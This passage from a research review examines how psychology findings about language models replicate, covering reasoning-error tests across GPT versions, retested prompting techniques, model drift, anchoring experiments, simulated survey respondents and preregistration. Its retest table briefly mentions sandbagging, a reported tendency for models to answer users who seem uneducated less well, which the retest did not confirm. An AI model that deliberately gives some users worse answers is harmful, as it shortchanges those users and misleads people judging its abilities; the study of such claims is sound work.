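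| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The tempting error became more common as the models improved. The smallest models often failed to understand the question, and GPT-3-curie's few correct answers seem to have been accidental, since nearly all were on problems where repeating a number from the question gives the right answer. The best GPT-3 models understood the question well enough to make the same error people make, and they made it more often than people did.

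The researchers also wrote 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption. In a well-known example, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who took them. Text-davinci-003 overlooked the false assumption in 72% of the questions, and people did in 64%. The share of correct answers rose from 18% for text-davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for ChatGPT-4.

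The change between models is far too large to result from chance in the choice of items. But the 150 reflection problems follow only three templates, so they provide less information than 150 unrelated problems would. The article does not mention preregistration.

### Whether ChatGPT had learned the problems

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, which the older models did not, but this explains only part of their success. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, but ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems, down from 95%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly.

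Another possibility is that the newer models had seen many such problems in training. The researchers tested how much exposure could help by giving text-davinci-003 solved examples before each question. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the widget problems after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the lily-pad problems after seven, and from 0% to 78% on the bat-and-ball problems after 30. A model can solve each type with a fixed procedure. For the lily pads, it subtracts one day from the total, and for the bat and ball, it subtracts the difference from the total and halves the result.

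In an earlier version of the paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), the researchers called it unlikely that OpenAI had trained the newer models on these tests. In the published article, they consider it likely that the models had encountered enough similar problems to answer them without working through them. They find this explanation less convincing for the semantic illusions, which also became easier for the models but have no common method of solution.

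The new wording therefore ruled out recall of the original answers, but the models could still have learned a method for solving this type of problem. A better test would use a problem that looks like the bat and ball but needs a different calculation, because a model relying on the learned method would get it wrong. The earlier version included such a test for text-davinci-003. Without the phrase "more than", the model solved every bat-and-ball problem, so its errors came from that misleading phrase and not from weak arithmetic. The published article reports no such test for the ChatGPT models.

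Contamination remains a concern with newer models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test, and most of the six models it tested became less accurate. When the questions referred to their subject only indirectly, accuracy in law and ethics fell by an average of 20 percentage points, although indirect questions may also be harder to understand.

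Although these errors have disappeared, recent models still make some other humanlike errors. In their 2024 review of machine psychology, Hagendorff and colleagues wrote that such biases had largely disappeared from the latest models, and suggested easy items or contamination as possible reasons. But *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, published in June 2026, found signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged how common certain words are. The size of the effect varied with the model and the language. On the card problem, the same models beat the human group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

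Models can also fail in ways that people do not. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, GPT-3.5 made humanlike errors more often than any other model tested, but in only 21.7% of its answers. Most of the models' wrong answers did not match any known human bias.

### Old prompting techniques on six newer models

Claims about how to improve a model's reasoning can become outdated in the same way. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) retested four published techniques for improving answers, along with a reported tendency, called sandbagging, for models to give worse answers to users who seem uneducated.

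The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 in June 2024, at temperature zero. The items came from five sets of reasoning problems, including the cognitive reflection problems. Many published items had errors or ambiguous wording, and 10.9% of the questions in one set had faulty punctuation. The researchers picked 150 sound items from each set, 750 in total, instead of repairing the faulty ones. They then compared each model's answers with and without the added text.

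| Technique | Change to the prompt | Original claim | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step" | Average improvement of 36% | No average gain |
| Emotional appeal | For example, "This is very important to my career" | Improvement of 115% on one set of tasks | Gain of about 1 point, not significant |
| Expert role | The model plays an expert on the subject | Better answers in 48.5% of comparisons | Gain of about 1 point, not significant |
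| Rereading | The question appears twice | Average gain of 2.7% on GPT models | Significant gain only for the two Llama models |
| Sandbagging | A description of the user as educated or uneducated | Worse answers for uneducated users | No significant difference |

The researchers had predicted that the improvements would not replicate, but they do not mention preregistration. Their retests were not exact replications, since they used different items, mostly different models and sometimes new wording. The original study of expert roles had a language model compare the quality of answers, while the retest measured accuracy, so both results could be right.

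The lack of significance is also weaker evidence for a single model than for all six together. Suppose a model gets 80% of 750 items right, and the analysis treats its answers with and without the technique as separate samples. The technique would have to raise accuracy by nearly six percentage points to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The original gain from rereading was less than half that. Comparing the two answers to each item could have detected smaller gains.

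### A wrong result, a changed model or a flawed test

The claim about emotional appeals is the clearest case of one that was wrong from the start. The original researchers tried 11 phrases and emphasised the results of the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original figures over all 11, the relative improvement was 4.42% on the tasks with the reported 115% gain, and 2.58% over all tasks. The small effect in the retest roughly matches these averages, so it can be explained without any change in the models.

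Changes in the models more plausibly explain the result for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters per answer even when not asked to reason. Asking it to reason raised the average to 931 but hardly changed its accuracy. For GPT-4o, the retest therefore compared answers with some reasoning to answers with more. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5 often gave no reasoning unless asked, and asking didn't significantly improve its accuracy either.

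In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models, comparing chain of thought (written step-by-step reasoning) with two kinds of direct answer. For one, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the other, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

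When asked for only a final answer, 29 open-weight models still wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of grade-school mathematics questions, and most of these longer answers contained steps towards the solution. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, wrote long answers to 79% of competition mathematics questions when asked for the answer alone. Asking it to work step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the answer-only request, and by 16.0 points over answers that the researchers had cut short. Its optional reasoning mode was off throughout.

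Written reasoning therefore still helps, though asking for it may add little. The 2.7-point figure is relevant to deciding whether to ask for reasoning, and the 16.0-point figure to judging how much the reasoning contributes. Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons had constrained the direct answer. They also note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A researcher repeating the bat-and-ball study's short-answer test on those models can't be sure of preventing the reasoning.

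Rereading may also help mainly when a model answers without reasoning step by step. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven models from four developers. When they asked the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in five of 28 combinations and hurt in one. They used a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.1, and had designed two of the tests to show the benefit of repetition.

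They attribute the gain to the order in which a model processes text. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the start of a question before it has seen the end. When the question is repeated, every word in the second copy can draw on the whole question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, which supports this explanation. Models that reason in writing often restate the question, so they may gain little from a second copy. This could be why rereading failed on most of the models in the 2024 retest, where they were free to reason, although those researchers did not test it.

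Flawed items could have affected the original results in either direction. Errors in the questions add noise, which can hide a real gain, but a technique might also raise scores by helping a model guess what a badly worded question means. Items that are too easy can also hide a gain, because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve. Vaugrante and colleagues mention this about the cognitive reflection problems.

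The 2024 study changed both the models and the items, so for most of the techniques its results don't show which change mattered. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to change one thing at a time. Running the old model on the old items would check the first result. Running a new model on the old items would show the effect of changing the model, and running the old model on the sound items would show the effect of the faulty ones.

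### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A model can change within months while keeping the same product name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

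The test contained only primes, so a program that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score 0%, though neither could recognise a prime number. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that neither version could do the task.

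Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own and published new figures in August.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, primes and composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, the same without "step by step" | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, primes and composites | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, the same without "step by step" | 50.5% | 60.4% |

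The new figures still show a large drop for GPT-4. If the March version had always answered "prime", it would have scored 50%, not 84%. The two teams may disagree because they chose different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about four in five composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. A model that detected small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

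The March version's replies fit this account. It correctly rejected 16450 because the number is even. For 19997, it listed the possible factors and ruled them all out without showing any division.

The June version of GPT-4 mostly stopped showing steps, and its average reply was 3.9 characters long, compared with 638.3 in March. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 24.4 points in March but by only 0.1 in June. For GPT-3.5, the request had no benefit in March but raised accuracy by 15.8 points in June. Researchers who tested this technique on GPT-4 in March and in June would therefore have reached opposite conclusions, each correct for the version tested.

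Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, much as psychologists distinguish competence from performance. Further training can change how a model responds to a prompt without removing the ability being tested. The drop from 84% to 51% is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed under this prompt, but it doesn't show that the June version had lost the ability to find easy factors, because it might have found them with a different prompt.

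### Changes without a new name

The March and June versions were dated separately, so a researcher could choose between them. A silent update is harder to deal with because the provider changes the model, or the system that runs it, without changing the name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies offer particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so they looked for unusually large and lasting shifts.

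Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none were found in the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. Publishing a model's parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same when another company runs it. A researcher who wants the same version must keep and run a copy.

The providers did not confirm the changes, so they are only suspected. Two companies replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method can detect very small changes and does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 might make no visible difference to a psychological test. It also needs access to probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on one large service provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies, and demonstrates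 it on 131 endpoints.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, discuss a 2024 study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same text-labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels varied enough to change whether later statistical results were significant. Labels from an open-weight Llama model run locally varied less than those from human coders.

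### What a test on a new version can show

GPT-4's near-perfect score on the reflection problems contradicts the claim that language models in general make these errors, but not the finding about text-davinci-003. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera draw the same distinction between replicability (same data, same model) and robustness (same data, different model or version).

If a new version gives the same result, the original is less likely to have been a mistake in the code or the scoring. A different result is harder to interpret, because the original may have been wrong or the model may have changed, and we can't determine which from the new data alone.

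According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months at the time. Once a model is withdrawn, other researchers can still rescore stored replies, rerun the statistics and give the same items to new people, but they can't test the model on new items or wordings. The model from the first false-belief study has been withdrawn.

The March and June comparison shows how useful stored replies can be. Chen and colleagues released all of theirs, including GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems. They had counted an answer as correct only if it could be run exactly as written, and the June version often added formatting marks that prevented this. A user removed the marks and resubmitted the June programs to the website that had set the problems. According to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, the website accepted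 35 of them, compared with five before the marks were removed and 26 of the March programs, so GPT-4's programming had improved on this measure.

The stored replies about prime numbers could not have settled that dispute because they included no composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor could test their explanation only because OpenAI still offered both versions of GPT-4.

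## Anchoring and the number of ways to run one experiment

Answers to the bat-and-ball problem changed when researchers tested newer models. A result can also change with the same model if researchers choose different wording, questions, settings or analysis. In a paper on preregistration at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Vaccaro shows how much these choices can matter in tests of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it.

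### Measuring anchoring

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The researchers had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the number had nothing to do with the question.

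The anchoring index expresses the gap between the estimates as a share of the gap between the anchors:

Index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. The other rows in the table are invented.

| Median estimate after 10 | Median estimate after 65 | Index | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
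| 25 | 45 | 0.36 | The human result |
| 28 | 28 | 0 | No anchoring |
| 10 | 65 | 1 | Estimates equal the anchors |
| 35 | 24 | −0.2 | Estimates move away from the anchors |

Vaccaro gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people.

### One experiment, 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro tested nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) and varied five other choices:

- the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model (a human-like persona, an incentive or nothing);
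- the distance of the anchor (high, medium or low);
- the delivery of the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the text or mentioned incidentally);
- the estimation question (five of them);
- the treatment of outliers (include or exclude).

Multiplying 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 gives 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index.

A specification curve plots all the results from lowest to highest, often with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. If nearly all the results fall on one side of zero, the direction of the finding depends little on the choices. If the marks for one model or question bunch at one end, that choice has a large effect.

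Vaccaro's curve runs from negative values through zero to values above 1. A researcher could therefore report humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, depending on which defensible specification they picked.

The range alone doesn't show how common each result was. Vaccaro's text doesn't give the share of specifications on each side of zero or the number of runs behind each index. With 2,430 estimates, chance alone can produce a wide range. If the true index were 0.4 in every specification, and random variation in the model's answers gave each estimate a standard error of 0.2, the lowest and highest estimates would still be around −0.3 and 1.1.

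Some of the choices also change what the experiment tests. People, too, may respond differently to a plausible anchor than to an absurd one. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. The simulation is good evidence that a single specification can't represent "anchoring in language models", but weaker evidence that the results are arbitrary.

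### Why the question matters

African countries make up about 28% of the United Nations. A model that has learned this figure can answer 28% whatever the anchor, which would give it an anchoring index of zero. A person who knew the figure would do the same.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The anchoring index was exactly 0 for facts the model could know and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, compared with a human baseline of about 0.49. According to the study, relying on the anchor may be sensible for invented quantities, because it is the only information available. A researcher who used only one type of question would have concluded that this model was either immune to anchoring or about twice as susceptible as people, depending on the type.

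A model's confidence, as well as its knowledge, may affect how it responds to anchors. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and moved towards them when they were less confident, even if their answers were accurate.

Older models also differed from one another. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), higher anchors generally raised the estimates of six models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, but sometimes lowered Llama 2's. The median shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The paper treats this comparison only as historical context because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from several.

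### Three models that agree

A researcher could pick three results from a larger set and report that three models from different companies all showed humanlike anchoring. Vaccaro calls this an "illusion of robustness", and most readers would find such a report reassuring.

The 2,430 specifications include 270 for each model. Suppose that each of the three families supplied three models, and that each model's index fell in the human range in a third of its specifications, independently of the other models. The indexes of any three models, one from each family, would then all fall in the range in about one specification in 27, or ten of the 270. There are 27 such trios, so the researcher would have about 270 reports of agreement to choose from, and every number in the chosen report could be correct.

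Searching for a significant result works the same way. If there is no effect and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Tests of similar prompts are not independent, so the real chance would usually be lower, but still well above 5%.

Vaccaro argues that low cost makes the problem worse for experiments on models than for experiments on people. Experiments on people also involve many researcher degrees of freedom, but each new version requires more participants and more money. Ordinary tests of AI systems are cheap to repeat, but they usually have fixed questions and scoring. Experiments on a model's behaviour are cheap and leave most choices open. Vaccaro lists about thirty such choices, including less obvious ones such as how often to retry after a refusal, whether to clear the model's memory between trials and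 how much text the model may write before answering.

Researchers can choose a prompt based on its results without being dishonest or even noticing. They may rewrite the prompt because the answers look odd, then stop when the answers look reasonable.

One sentence in the prompt can change a finding. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* also adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people's answers follow a group that is obviously wrong about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine group task, but it did in 83.3% of the critical trials when the prompt said that this was a replication of Asch's experiment. Two Llama models almost never followed the group under either prompt, so the effect of the sentence also depended on the model.

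### Simulated survey answers

Researchers have similar freedom when they simulate participants. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tried 252 settings for simulating the same 85 people. These people had completed one questionnaire about belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve, and another comparing their gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. The settings combined nine models, different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of presenting the questions (all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one item at a time).

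Cummins judged the simulations by three standards. The first was whether they ranked people correctly. No setting did this well, with correlations between simulated and real scores ranging from −0.24 to 0.40 for belief in a just world and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings. The second was whether the simulated answers had the right distribution. For belief in a just world, they were on average nearly four times as far from the human distribution as two random halves of the human sample were from each other.

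The third standard was the correlation between the two questionnaires, which was 0.26 in people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, given detailed demographics and one item at a time. Changing only the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1.5 gave correlations of 0.17, 0.00 and −0.18, respectively.

No setting was best by every standard. Settings that ranked people more accurately by their belief in a just world were slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires.

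Part of the spread comes from the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24. The median error of the simulations was 0.26, so a typical simulation was roughly as accurate as a survey of about 40 people. But sampling error doesn't explain all of the spread. If the 232 settings that gave a usable correlation had differed only by chance, with 85 simulated people in each, their estimates would have ranged from about −0.1 to 0.5. Researchers can also reduce the error of a human survey by recruiting more people, but generating more answers doesn't remove the error caused by a poor setting.

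### The reanalysis of Argyle and colleagues

Cummins then returned to an influential 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to simulate respondents to a survey about the 2016 American election. The model received all but one of a real person's answers and predicted the missing one. Argyle and colleagues compared how strongly each pair of answers, such as party and vote, was related in the predictions and in the survey. Across the pairs, the two sets of strengths correlated at 0.72.

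Cummins repeated the task with 66 settings, using 500 of the respondents. Fifty-three settings produced enough usable answers, and their correlations with the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Some models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. Without those three items, all 66 settings could be compared, and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

The reanalysis shows that a correlation of 0.72 applies to one specification and can't serve as a general measure of how well models simulate voters. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong. That result was better than the median setting, and it was better than all 53 when measured by how closely the strength of relationships in the predictions matched the human data. GPT-3's relationships differed from the human ones by 0.05 on average, against 0.08 to 0.19 for the new settings, although the smaller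 sample may have added to the newer errors.

Half of the 66 settings withheld the person's party and ideology, which are obvious clues to a vote, but five of the ten best settings were among them. The highest correlation came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, which many researchers would have rejected as too random. In the first study, the same model and temperature with full demographics had done worse than most settings at estimating the correlation between questionnaires. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that a setting that worked in one study will work in another.

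Researchers can instead choose a setting using half of the human data and test it on the other half. In the first study, the best setting gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the true figure was 0.165, but −0.02 in the second, where the true figure was 0.357. In the election study, which had far more participants, the chosen setting scored 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. The method can work, but it needs a large human sample, which reduces the savings that make simulation attractive. Cummins does not mention preregistering either study.

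### Separating the prompt from the personality

A wide spread of results across prompts shows that prompts matter, but not whether they matter more than the trait the researcher wants to measure. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects directly in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave 13 small open-weight models two personality questionnaires and asked them to answer as one of five people with different descriptions. If the method works, the answers should depend mainly on who is being described.

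The researchers also prepared five equivalent versions of four parts of the prompt: the wording of the description, the task instruction, the wording of the item and the labels on the answers, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. Combining these gave 625 prompts for each person and item. They call a change in the answers that comes from equivalent prompts a prompt artifact, and they calculated its share of the explained variation:

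Artifact share = variation explained by the four prompt parts / (variation explained by the four prompt parts + variation explained by the person described)

If the person described explained 20% of the variation and the prompt parts together explained 25%, the artifact share would be 25/45, or 56%.

Switching between two equivalent prompts typically changed the answers by half a point to one point on the five-point scale. The artifact share was above 50% for many items, including some in the largest models tested, which had 14 billion parameters. In most models, changing the task instruction and the answer labels had more effect than rewording the description or the item, though researchers tend to take more care over the items than over the labels.

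The exact share depends on the design. Five people with more sharply contrasting personalities would have explained more of the variation, and the calculation compares the sum of four sources of artifact with one source of real difference. The description also mattered more in larger models, so these results may not apply to the strongest current systems. Stable results can also mean that a model is ignoring parts of the prompt, which is apparently why the smallest Llama model hardly reacted to some of the changes.

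### What a plan has to fix

A plan to "test GPT-4 for anchoring" would leave nearly all of these choices open. Vaccaro therefore proposes a preregistration template for experiments on models. The table lists its main fields.

| Field | What the researcher records | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, and the access date; for an open-weight model, the exact file and any compression | One product name can cover several models |
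| Prompts | Every word the model will receive, including system messages and examples | A summary hides small changes in wording |
| Settings | Temperature, other sampling settings and random seeds | The researcher could adjust them until the answers look right |
| Limits and retries | Maximum length, time limits and number of retries | Extra attempts or room to reason can favour one condition |
| Exclusions | Rules for refusals, filtered replies and unreadable answers | Dropping or retrying refusals can change the result |
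| Analysis | The main outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting it | The researcher could choose the outcome that worked |
| Pilot history | The prompts and models already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | The final prompt may be the one that gave the expected answer |
| Planned variations | Every model, prompt and range of settings, and how to combine the results | The researcher could report only the favourable ones |
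| Staged decisions | Rules for changing the design after a pilot | The researcher could invent a reason for the change later |

If a second model will score the answers, the plan also includes that model's version and prompt. The researcher states which outputs and code will be public and confirms that data collection has not begun.

The pilot history field differs most from usual practice in studies of people. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is a normal part of developing a test, but a reader needs to know about it to judge the result. The staged decisions allow some flexibility. For example, a researcher might write that the main study will use harder items from a reserve set if pilot accuracy is above 90%.

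Lin likewise recommends registering in stages, so that researchers can develop a prompt before they commit to it. Lin also recommends that researchers state in the plan which comparisons they will group together when correcting for chance findings, since ten prompts and five models allow 50 comparisons.

### When a run costs a dollar

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) question the value of preregistration. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro, who quotes them, replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because it removes the main obstacle to searching for a result. The objection would also apply to reviews of published studies, since anyone can reanalyse those studies at almost no cost, yet researchers now widely accept registration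 for such reviews.

The reply is correct, since searching through different versions of an experiment is easier to do and to hide when each takes little time or money. But this also helps critics, who can try another wording the same afternoon, which is rarely possible with people. The critics of the GPT-3 analogy study did something like this, although OpenAI withdrew the model before one team had finished.

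In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues accept that "prompt hacking" is easy and suggest two remedies. The first is to repeat an experiment under many variations. They took a scenario in which a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, translated it into ten languages, and had GPT-4 write ten similar scenarios and ten designed to produce different answers. Using many variations is much better than using one prompt, and having a model write some of them limits the researchers' control. But a researcher who has not committed to a set of variations can still choose which ones to report.

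Their second remedy is to publish the code. Vaccaro answers that shared code lets others reproduce the reported specification but doesn't show which others the researcher tried and dropped. It also leaves readers to search for problems, and they have less time than the researcher and know less about the study's history. This reply also succeeds. Public code and preregistration serve different purposes, and Vaccaro's template includes both.

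### Registering after the fact

A harder objection is that a researcher can run the whole study in private, find a prompt that works and then register it as a new plan. Vaccaro answers that the pilot history and signed statement create a record, which makes lying riskier.

I find this reply only partly convincing. Rehearsing a study with 500 people would be expensive and hard to hide, but rehearsing it with a model takes minutes. If the temperature is zero, the registered run will give nearly the same answers as the rehearsal, so the researcher knows the result before the study officially starts. Ordinary preregistration works because the data do not exist yet. In a comparison of humans and models, registering before recruiting anyone therefore protects the human half of the study but not the model half.

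Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, offer a better solution. The researcher develops the study on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the main test on the first of these to come out. Because that model doesn't exist when the study is registered, the researcher can't adjust the prompt to suit it. The eligibility rules must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Among the models Thomas and colleagues followed, the wait would have averaged about two weeks.

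The researchers tested the idea on two labelling tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, when the later day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings. They counted a false finding when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time.

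Across 20 models, 17 of 23 false findings about the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 about the diaries (72.7%) did not recur in the next model. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own test on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven false findings from the previous model did not recur in it.

These rates partly reflect the low thresholds. With 100 diary pairs, a model guessing at random would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. About 24% of all usable diary results passed the threshold, and 27% of the false findings carried over to the next model, so an earlier false finding made another only slightly more likely. This suggests that many false findings were chance results, which any fresh test should remove. The study provides less evidence about prompts that push every model in the same direction, because that bias would remain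 when the model changed.

True effects replicated on the next model about as well as they would have in a second test on the same model. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, and the next model detected the difference about as often as the original model did on resampled data.

Repeating an experiment on other models suits claims about language models in general. It is less suited to claims about one version, because a result that disappears on the next model may still have been true of the old one. For example, GPT-3 made the bat-and-ball error, but a test on GPT-4 would not have shown it.

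### Any one specification is arbitrary

Even a registered specification is only one of thousands. Vaccaro agrees, and suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, such as a specification curve or an average.

If the researcher keeps to it, a registered set of prompts supports a broader claim than a single registered prompt, although someone still has to choose the prompts. If half of them are poor, the average will be poor too. Readers can see which prompts were chosen and may reasonably object to them.

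Vaccaro also answers two general worries, that preregistration favours significance tests and that it discourages unexpected discoveries. A plan can equally specify an estimate or a prediction, and researchers can still report unexpected discoveries as long as they label them as exploratory.

Preregistration also can't settle what an effect means, as the dispute over GPT-4o's essays about Putin showed.

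### How common preregistration is

There seems to be no published count of how many model studies are preregistered. The cases in the earlier sections are not a random sample, but they suggest that preregistration is established but not standard. The first false-belief study, the comparison of children and models on analogies, the GPT-4o dissonance experiment, the twelve language experiments and the Many Labs 2 simulation were all preregistered. The original GPT-3 analogy study, the first tests of GPT-3's reasoning errors and the papers on both sides of the grammar dispute do not mention preregistration.

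Preregistered replications of findings about models seem to be rarer still. The repeat of the GPT-3 analogy tests, the 41-model study of false beliefs and the critics' experiments on GPT-4o do not mention preregistration. The Many Labs 2 simulation was preregistered, but its aim was to reproduce human findings with a model, not to repeat someone else's comparison of humans and models. The only registered report among these cases is the 39-laboratory study of cognitive dissonance, and it tested only people.

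## What a credible comparison requires

To be credible, even a preregistered comparison needs a test that measures the right thing in the model, the same conditions for people and models, a sound human baseline, and a rule for deciding when two scores match.

### Whether the test measures the same thing in a model

A test is valid for a purpose if there is evidence that its scores mean what the researcher takes them to mean. Psychologists collect this evidence separately for each population. A questionnaire that works for adults needs new evidence before anyone uses it on children or language models.

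In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) applied seven requirements from the professional standards for psychological testing to 25 studies of models from June 2022 to September 2023. Eighteen studies did not investigate validity, although 13 of those discussed it. Sixteen did nothing to ensure that the test items were new to the model. Only four studies worked on both problems, and three of them belong to the false-belief dispute: Kosinski's, Ullman's and the first by Trott and colleagues. The sample covers only the field's first years, so it doesn't show how common these gaps are now.

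Comparing averages also requires measurement invariance, because without it equal averages can reflect different things. For example, a questionnaire might ask for agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and reverse the score for the introvert item. A person in the middle answers 3 to both and averages 3. A model that tends to agree with everything answers 4 to both. The reversed item becomes 2, so the model also averages 3, but its score reflects a habit of agreeing. Lin cites research in which models endorsed both statements.

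Statisticians test for invariance by checking whether the items relate to one another, and to the trait, in the same way in both groups. This requires respondents who differ from one another, but runs of one model differ mostly by chance. A study of a single model can therefore rarely establish invariance, and the researcher should make a narrower claim. Lin recommends naming a result after the behaviour the test measured, for example "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness", unless there is evidence that the human term applies.

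### Controls for shortcuts

Researchers who study infants and animals have long had to test minds that can't explain their answers. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the replication of the GPT-3 analogy study, recommended these researchers' methods in a lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, builds on an essay by the developmental psychologist Michael Frank and recommends a guide by Anna Ivanova.

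Mitchell's best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission concluded in 1904 that the ability was genuine, since Hans could answer even when the trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then added two controls and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading small changes in people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

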